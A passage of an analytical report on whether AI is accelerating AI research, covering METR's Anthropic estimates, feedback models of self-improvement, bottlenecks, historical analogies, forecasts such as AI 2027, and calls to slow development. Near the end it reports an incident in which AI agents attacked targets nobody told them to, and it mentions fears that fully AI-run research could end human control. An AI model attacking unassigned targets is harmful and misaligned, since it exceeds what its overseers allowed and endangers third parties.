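| Anthropic's merged code, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much per person per day |
| Anthropic staff on its best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times as productive |
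| Anthropic's index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate, partly due to AI |

It is often unclear what people mean by such multiples. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one strict definition of the fourfold claim, under which Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and every technical employee instead worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

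People can also honestly report large gains in speed that add little value. METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but if only one chart was worth making, the other nine add little value.

Surveys can also understate AI's effect. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options, and cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

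### Trials of software developers

That research includes a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and for each task METR chose at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But according to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

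The trial is poor evidence about AI in late 2026, because the tools have improved greatly since then, but it is still useful evidence about how accurate self-reports are. The developers thought they were working about 1.5 times as fast as they were. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same proportion, their twelvefold gain would shrink to eightfold. An error of that size can't explain the whole gap between the polls and the index. Much of the gap must have other causes, unless people misjudge the effects of AI agents far more than they misjudged those of earlier tools.

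METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the trial had become harder to run. METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Developers who benefit most from AI have the most reason to avoid a trial in which they may have to work without it, and their absence makes AI look less useful. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long they spent on each task. The raw results gave some sign of a speed-up. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

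A trial like this is also a poor basis for forecasting AI progress, because it measures only how quickly people finish tasks that someone has already chosen. A laboratory's progress depends just as much on which experiments its researchers choose and how long those experiments take.

### When improvement speeds up by itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, it doesn't follow that the pace will keep rising. AI makes research more productive, but each advance also uses up some of the easier ideas. The research-effort equation shows which effect is stronger:

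yearly growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI methods and *S* is research effort. Suppose people supply an amount of effort *H*, and better AI multiplies it:

*S* = *H* × *A*^*φ*

The exponent *φ* is the percentage by which research effort rises when methods become 1% more efficient. Putting this into the first equation gives

yearly growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *H*^*λ* × *A*^(*λφ* − *β*)

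If the human effort *H* stays constant, growth speeds up only when the last exponent is positive, so that *λφ* is greater than *β*. Dividing by *β* gives the feedback condition:

*φ* × *λ*/*β* > 1

The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort. If *λ* and *β* are both 1 and *φ* is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 24%, because the problems get harder faster than AI gets more helpful. If *φ* is 1.2 instead, each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%, even with no additional people.

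Full automation of research would not guarantee that improvement speeds up by itself. If AI did all the work, and methods that were twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, *φ* would be 1. Improvement would then speed up by itself only if the returns to research effort were above 1. In their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, but it is far too uncertain to show whether the returns are above 1.

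Feedback below the threshold still matters. If human effort grows at a steady rate, the growth of *A* eventually settles at

(*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *H* / (1 − *φ* × *λ*/*β*)

Without feedback, the denominator would be 1, so a feedback strength (*φ* × *λ*/*β*) of 0.5 doubles the long-run rate of improvement, and a strength of 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as high. In both cases the rate then stays constant, and improvement would slow if people stopped adding effort.

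METR's result therefore doesn't show that AI progress at Anthropic has become self-sustaining. In the earlier example, methods had to go from becoming 3 times as efficient each year to 34 times, which is about 3.2 times the exponential growth rate. A feedback strength of about 0.7 would eventually produce that, and a lower strength would be enough if growth in training compute also made the AI researchers more capable. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes, using a different model, that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying and can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up.

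A one-off gain would look much the same at first. If AI agents made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, the rate of progress would double (with *λ* equal to 1) and then gradually fall back, as it does after a single doubling of staff. Anthropic's faster trend covers only about a year, which is too short to distinguish a temporary surge from a lasting change.

### How strong the feedback is now

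Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) described the first version of their work in a July note for METR. They asked whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", and avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it in so many ways. They found reasons why an acceleration might fade, but considered none of them overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid one. They were least sure how much progress in methods speeds up as models become more capable.

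The September version of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written with seven other economists, gives a rough estimate. It splits *φ* into two steps, from better methods to more capable models and from more capable models to more research effort. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Both research effort and the efficiency of methods have roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research effort are about 1.
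2. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
3. With returns of 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep the growth rate from falling. That requires about 15% more research productivity for each point.
4. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest an actual gain of about 9% a point since the launch of coding agents.

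At a gain of 9% per point, research effort rises only about 1.5-fold by the time efficiency has doubled. The feedback strength is therefore about 0.6, below the threshold of 1. The paper adds that the gain per point seems to be rising, so the feedback strength could reach the threshold soon.

This estimate depends heavily on the first step. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort still triples, the returns to effort are about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, which the existing 9% would already exceed. If research effort has instead grown fivefold a year while methods improved threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Effort may well have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months, though the starting share was probably tiny.

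The 9% comes from the same kind of self-report that developers got wrong in METR's trial. Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues call for AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and how fast their methods are improving. METR saw some of these data at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed the details.

More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which are used to make AI more capable still. This feedback loop can add to the one from research, so progress might become self-sustaining even if research alone weren't enough. It is slower than the feedback from better software because companies need time to build data centres and power supplies.

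### Shortages of compute for experiments

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment may still take thousands of chips for weeks. Most research compute goes to such experiments. One estimate the economists cite puts only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute in final training runs, and the rest in experiments and other training.

How much this limits progress depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If the two must be used in fixed proportions, even a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips. If better researchers can choose more informative experiments or learn as much from smaller ones, progress can continue. Whitfill and Wu earlier tried to measure this trade-off from changes in wages and chip prices, but their results were inconclusive.

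Companies' budgets are a rough guide to how much researchers' productivity affects total research effort. If a company divides its spending efficiently, an input's share of that spending is roughly the percentage by which research effort rises when the input grows by 1%. One study estimated that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, making every researcher 12 times as productive would multiply total research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. If the share were a fifth, effort would grow 1.6-fold. So even if Anthropic's staff are right in reporting that they are 12 times as productive, progress might be only about twice as fast.

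METR found no evidence that a lack of experiment compute, training compute, data or new ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its current view. An investigation of this kind could also miss a shortage that would take more than a year to appear.

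### Work that AI can't yet do

As AI speeds up other work, the tasks it can't speed up will come to take most of the time. If those tasks make up a fifth of a project, making everything else instant speeds up the project only fivefold. If AI learns to do enough of them to reduce that share to a twentieth, the limit rises to 20-fold. Progress in automation can therefore look modest for a long time and then have a much larger effect as AI takes over the last tasks.

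People are still involved in most code changes at Google DeepMind, and AI mainly assists people at Anthropic too. Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of the work to automate, since models did poorly when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations.

AI is likely to speed up some parts of model-building far more than others, which could cause bursts of progress that then fade. If two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, total compute can fall by at most half. Some gains also have a fixed limit. If software uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, perfect software could at most double the output. Tom's Hardware reports that in an Anthropic test of making training code run faster, the best result rose from roughly 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A similar gain in real training is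 unlikely, because test code may leave more room for improvement than code that engineers have tuned for years.

A self-sustaining acceleration could also stay limited to certain kinds of work. Many tasks in research on AI methods have a clear score, such as reducing the compute needed to reach a given prediction error. Models might become much better than people at these tasks, and so keep improving their own methods, while improving slowly at work with no clear score. Mathematics and much of programming would probably benefit, but the effect on the wider economy could be much smaller.

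## Arguments and forecasts about whether AI will follow past patterns

People who use history to predict AI's future often leave part of their argument unstated. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Technologies that reach practical use usually keep improving for decades, each at a fairly stable rate.
2. AI is a technology of the same kind and improves for the same reasons.
3. Whatever makes it improve will keep operating about as strongly as it does now.
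4. Therefore AI will keep improving for decades at a fairly stable rate.

The statistical records only partly support the first premise. They mostly cover successful technologies, yet about a fifth of the technologies in them showed no clear improvement. Rates also differ so much that the premise supports a prediction of continued progress but not of how much. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises. People who expect AI to slow down soon usually reject the third, arguing that spending can't keep growing as it has. People who expect an acceleration usually reject the second, arguing that no earlier technology could do research.

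Other writers use the same history to argue that society takes decades to absorb a new technology. That could be true even if the most advanced systems improve very fast.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will follow past patterns is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own limits on its speed. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, but they give no probabilities and don't claim that AI will stop improving.

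Economic history has examples of such delays. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Nicholas Crafts' finding that steam did not noticeably raise British productivity until after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. Jason Crawford, in an essay for Roots of Progress (2024), writes that railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods between stations and farms, and that farmers still ploughed with horses two centuries after Newcomen's steam engine.

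*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from the technology think tank ITIF, applies the argument to the technology itself. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s and machine learning from the 1950s. ITIF attributes AI's recent success to internet data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing rather than a fundamental breakthrough. But progress built on old ideas isn't always gradual. Newcomen's steam engine barely improved for half a century before Smeaton and Watt made it far more efficient.

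Critics also question whether slow effects would show that AI is like past technologies. *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. Crawford and Kishtainy both accept that later transitions have been faster than earlier ones, so history gives reason to expect a delay but doesn't show how long it will be.

Slow adoption would affect frontier AI development mainly by reducing its funding. If customers took decades to find uses for AI, revenue would disappoint investors and research spending would fall. This hasn't happened so far, and the industry's revenue has grown about fourfold in a year.

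Delays in adoption should matter least inside AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have built it. Narayanan discussed these companies in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated the company's research tasks. He pointed out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet these companies still need engineers and their output has risen only moderately. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between well-defined tasks. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas.

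METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI, is evidence that automating tasks can speed up research a lot. It doesn't refute Narayanan's view that people will remain a bottleneck, because people at Anthropic still direct the work. Narayanan makes an exception for research that AI runs entirely without people. He thinks such research could end human control, and he would rather governments regulated it than limited computing power. Even if AI did run research this way, he doubts that superintelligence would follow, because he thinks there are other bottlenecks outside AI research.

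### Reasons to expect an earlier slowdown

The growth in AI's inputs can't last as long as the growth in inputs to many earlier technologies did. Research effort on chips grew about 7% a year for decades, while OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. Four more years at that pace would give the company about 490 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, roughly 25 times as many as all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

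A large increase in spending can also make progress look faster than it will be later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), considered this explanation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's earlier trend. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. A jump of that size brings forward later gains, and a company can't repeat it every few months.

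METR says faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, but other spending may have contributed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by Dean Ball, notes that AI companies have enormously increased the compute they use to run AI agents that do research. If those agents caused the speed-up, then it also depends on growing budgets.

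AI may also have made its fastest progress on the tasks that are easiest to check. Naam compares benchmark results with AI companies' records of their own work. In those records, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. People who know a project well may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whose work METR measures, but even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three to four times as long as the figures from company records.

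A constant gap would only delay progress on real work. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress on real work is slower. He has only a few months of comparable data, too few to show that the gap will keep growing.

People who expect faster progress reply that better chips and methods would keep AI improving even if spending levelled off. The slowdown may also come too late to prevent an acceleration. OpenAI planned spending that would increase its compute quickly until about 2028, and some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research before then.

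### Reasons to expect faster improvement

The main argument for an acceleration is that AI contributes to AI research. Ball replies that technologies have often helped to produce better versions of themselves. Smiths used iron to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. He calls this "weak recursion" and uses "strong recursion" for a technology that plans and carries out the development of its successor without people. He knows of no case of strong recursion in history and sees almost no evidence of it at AI companies. Ball works at OpenAI but wrote this in a personal capacity.

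His distinction matters a great deal for human control but less for the rate of improvement, because weak recursion could meet the feedback condition and cause a long acceleration while people are still in charge.

In September, Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, as in the feedback condition, the present strength would be 0.1 to 0.2, enough to raise the long-run rate of improvement by 11% to 25%. Using METR's later report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Either Naam's estimate was too low, METR's is too high, or much of the present gain is temporary. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

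AI systems that do research are also easy to copy. A person takes decades to become a researcher, but a company can run another copy of a trained model whenever it has spare chips. Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten workers with GPT-5's abilities, and that the world's chips could do the work of about 100 million such workers. But copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. If *λ*, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers do only ten times as much useful work. The copies also use chips that the company could have used for experiments.

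A third argument is that AI is already outside the historical range, because it is getting cheaper faster than even computing did in its best decade. That rate is high, but it isn't necessarily rising. The costs of fast-improving technologies have also been the hardest to predict, so AI's speed is a reason to take a wider range of outcomes seriously, including a sharp slowdown.

### The choice of comparison

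The conclusion of the argument by analogy depends on which technologies count as similar to AI. The table shows how the cost of a job that AI can do for $1,000 today would change.

| AI treated as | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A typical improving technology | 7% | $480 |
| A stage of computing | 34% | $16 |
| A case of its own, at its rate since 2023 | 92% | less than a millionth of a cent |

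The last figure isn't a sensible forecast, but it shows how quickly a few years of data can lead to an absurd result.

AI can reasonably be compared with the typical technology because it has costs and customers like any other. It can also be compared with computing because it runs on computer chips, and ITIF treats it as the latest step in a sequence that includes mainframes, personal computers and the internet. Computing is the better match, but the 34% average mostly reflects hardware. Much of AI's improvement comes from methods and training data, which can change without a new factory.

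Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, suggest classifying generative AI by its effect on the economy. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to new products and factory layouts. The microscope was what economists call an "invention of a method of invention" because it made research more productive. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

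Methods of invention have no typical rate of improvement, so classifying AI as one doesn't give a rate for AI. It also doesn't guarantee lasting acceleration, because a research tool that stops improving gives only a temporary boost if problems keep getting harder.

For the next year or two, AI's own record is the best guide to its rate of improvement, because seven years of measurements are more informative about AI than an average over chemicals and metals. Other technologies are more useful for judging how long a fast rate can last, since AI's record is too short to show that. But few technologies on record have improved at anything like AI's pace, and all of those were successes. With so few cases, a forecaster can easily pick the comparison that supports what they already believed.

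### Predictions of a plateau

Forecasts are a better test of these views. In November 2024, after press reports that new models from OpenAI and Google were only slightly better than their predecessors, many commentators concluded that AI was levelling off. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, said generative models were no longer getting exponentially better. She cited Ilya Sutskever, who had popularised building ever larger language models, as saying that this approach had levelled off.

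The broad prediction failed. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 16 points in the 21 months before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and 24 points in the 21 months after. Commentators who meant only that adding data and compute alone brought smaller gains than before were closer to the truth, since many of the later gains came from post-training and longer reasoning. Olson mentioned o1 as a new path, and her comparison of AI to aviation, which changed direction instead of stopping, held up better than her claim about the trend.

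Another wave of doubt followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and some disappointed readers turned to *AI as Normal Technology*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that they had been sceptical of the earlier story about scaling, but that these readers might have misunderstood their work. Their thesis is about society's response to AI, so one weak model doesn't support it, nor does a run of strong models refute it. Its main prediction will take decades to test.

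### Trend lines, surveys and panels

People who extended past trends did better, though they tended to predict too little progress on benchmarks. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5, the longest would have reached about four hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released that month, was three times as long, though very uncertain. But similar extrapolations were far too high for the companies' own work, according to Naam's figures.

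Panels of forecasters have also underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. One event can't show that the probabilities were wrong, but the specialists' forecast was somewhat better.

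Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover events too far in the future for the forecasts to be scored yet. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in their survey a year earlier. That 13-year shift suggests that neither date deserves much confidence.

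Todd listed in advance what to watch for, which made his view easier to test. He expected Mythos Preview to manage tasks of about six hours with 80% success if Anthropic's index measured the model's progress correctly. METR's result was four hours, according to Naam. Todd also asked whether the next big releases would beat the trend on Epoch's index, and public models have stayed close to that trend. These tests gave little sign of a new acceleration, while METR found a large one in Anthropic's internal data. The results differ partly because the best models were not yet public, so tests of released models can miss a recent change.

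Forecasters with more knowledge of the field were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

### The AI Futures Project

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander judged that it could pass for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the years since. Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge.

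That scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and described AI automating coding and AI research by 2027. The group has since pushed back its dates for two milestones, then moved them earlier again. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

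| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding | 2027 |
| Group's update, around January 2026 | Autonomous coding | early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | even chance before 2029 |
| Eli Lifland, before METR's November report | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 |
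| All the update's authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |

The January entry comes from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The early 2026 dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's earlier date comes from Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

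These changes in the forecasts were large for the amount of new data. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly and said they were somewhat more confident. They also acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Less than three months later, METR's report implied a speed-up to which even Kokotajlo's version of their model had assigned a probability of less than 4%.

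To get their factor of 1.7, Lifland and colleagues counted only the 80% of Anthropic's speed-up that METR attributed to AI. They then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's automation chart gives late 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
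- Keeping only those runs of their full model that match a factor of 1.7 gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if they also require a factor of 1.2 for May 2026.

The methods agree fairly well, but most rely on the same company's index, staff surveys or charts, so an error in those sources would affect several results. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, barely higher than the factor of 1.2 six months earlier, in May. If AI's contribution were 1.7, the part above 1 would have grown 3.5-fold over the same period, from 0.2 to 0.7. The evidence so far is consistent with either a nearly flat path or a steep one.

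The group's record so far is mixed. METR estimates that AI's effect on research is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but Naam estimates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Nobody can score the dates for full automation yet because none has passed. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Zvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

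### Deliberate slowing

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody will deliberately slow AI development by much. Forecasters can't tell from past rates of improvement whether that assumption will hold, because it depends on decisions by companies and governments.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, his reasons were that AI was starting to help build its successors across the industry and that, in a recent incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then reaching a global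 agreement, which might include a speed limit on self-improvement.

Amodei asked for slower AI development, whereas a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) reports that he hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. If the companies halved their pace, a model that would have taken one year to build would take two.

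Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with the general aim. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but said that a handful of companies must not control the technology. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. Rules that slow everyone can protect the leading companies, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But the sale also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid alarming investors.

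The frontier has shown little sign of slowing so far. OpenAI had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold in September. At the recent pace, Epoch's index rises about 0.6 points in two weeks, which is too little to notice. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its speed, and ETV Bharat points out that this finding covers the period in which Amodei made his appeal. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

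A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a way for developers and governments to slow or pause together. Amodei later asked for exemptions from competition law, which can forbid such agreements between rivals. Altman said the companies could begin without exemptions.

A speed limit would also need a measure of speed. Zvi writes in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its base models predict text. This measure would miss progress from post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains without a new base model.

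Calls for stronger action have grown since METR's report. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until safety and security are much better. These forecasts could help prevent what they predict by persuading companies to slow down. If no superhuman AI researcher then appeared in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether the forecasters had been wrong or the slowdown had prevented it.
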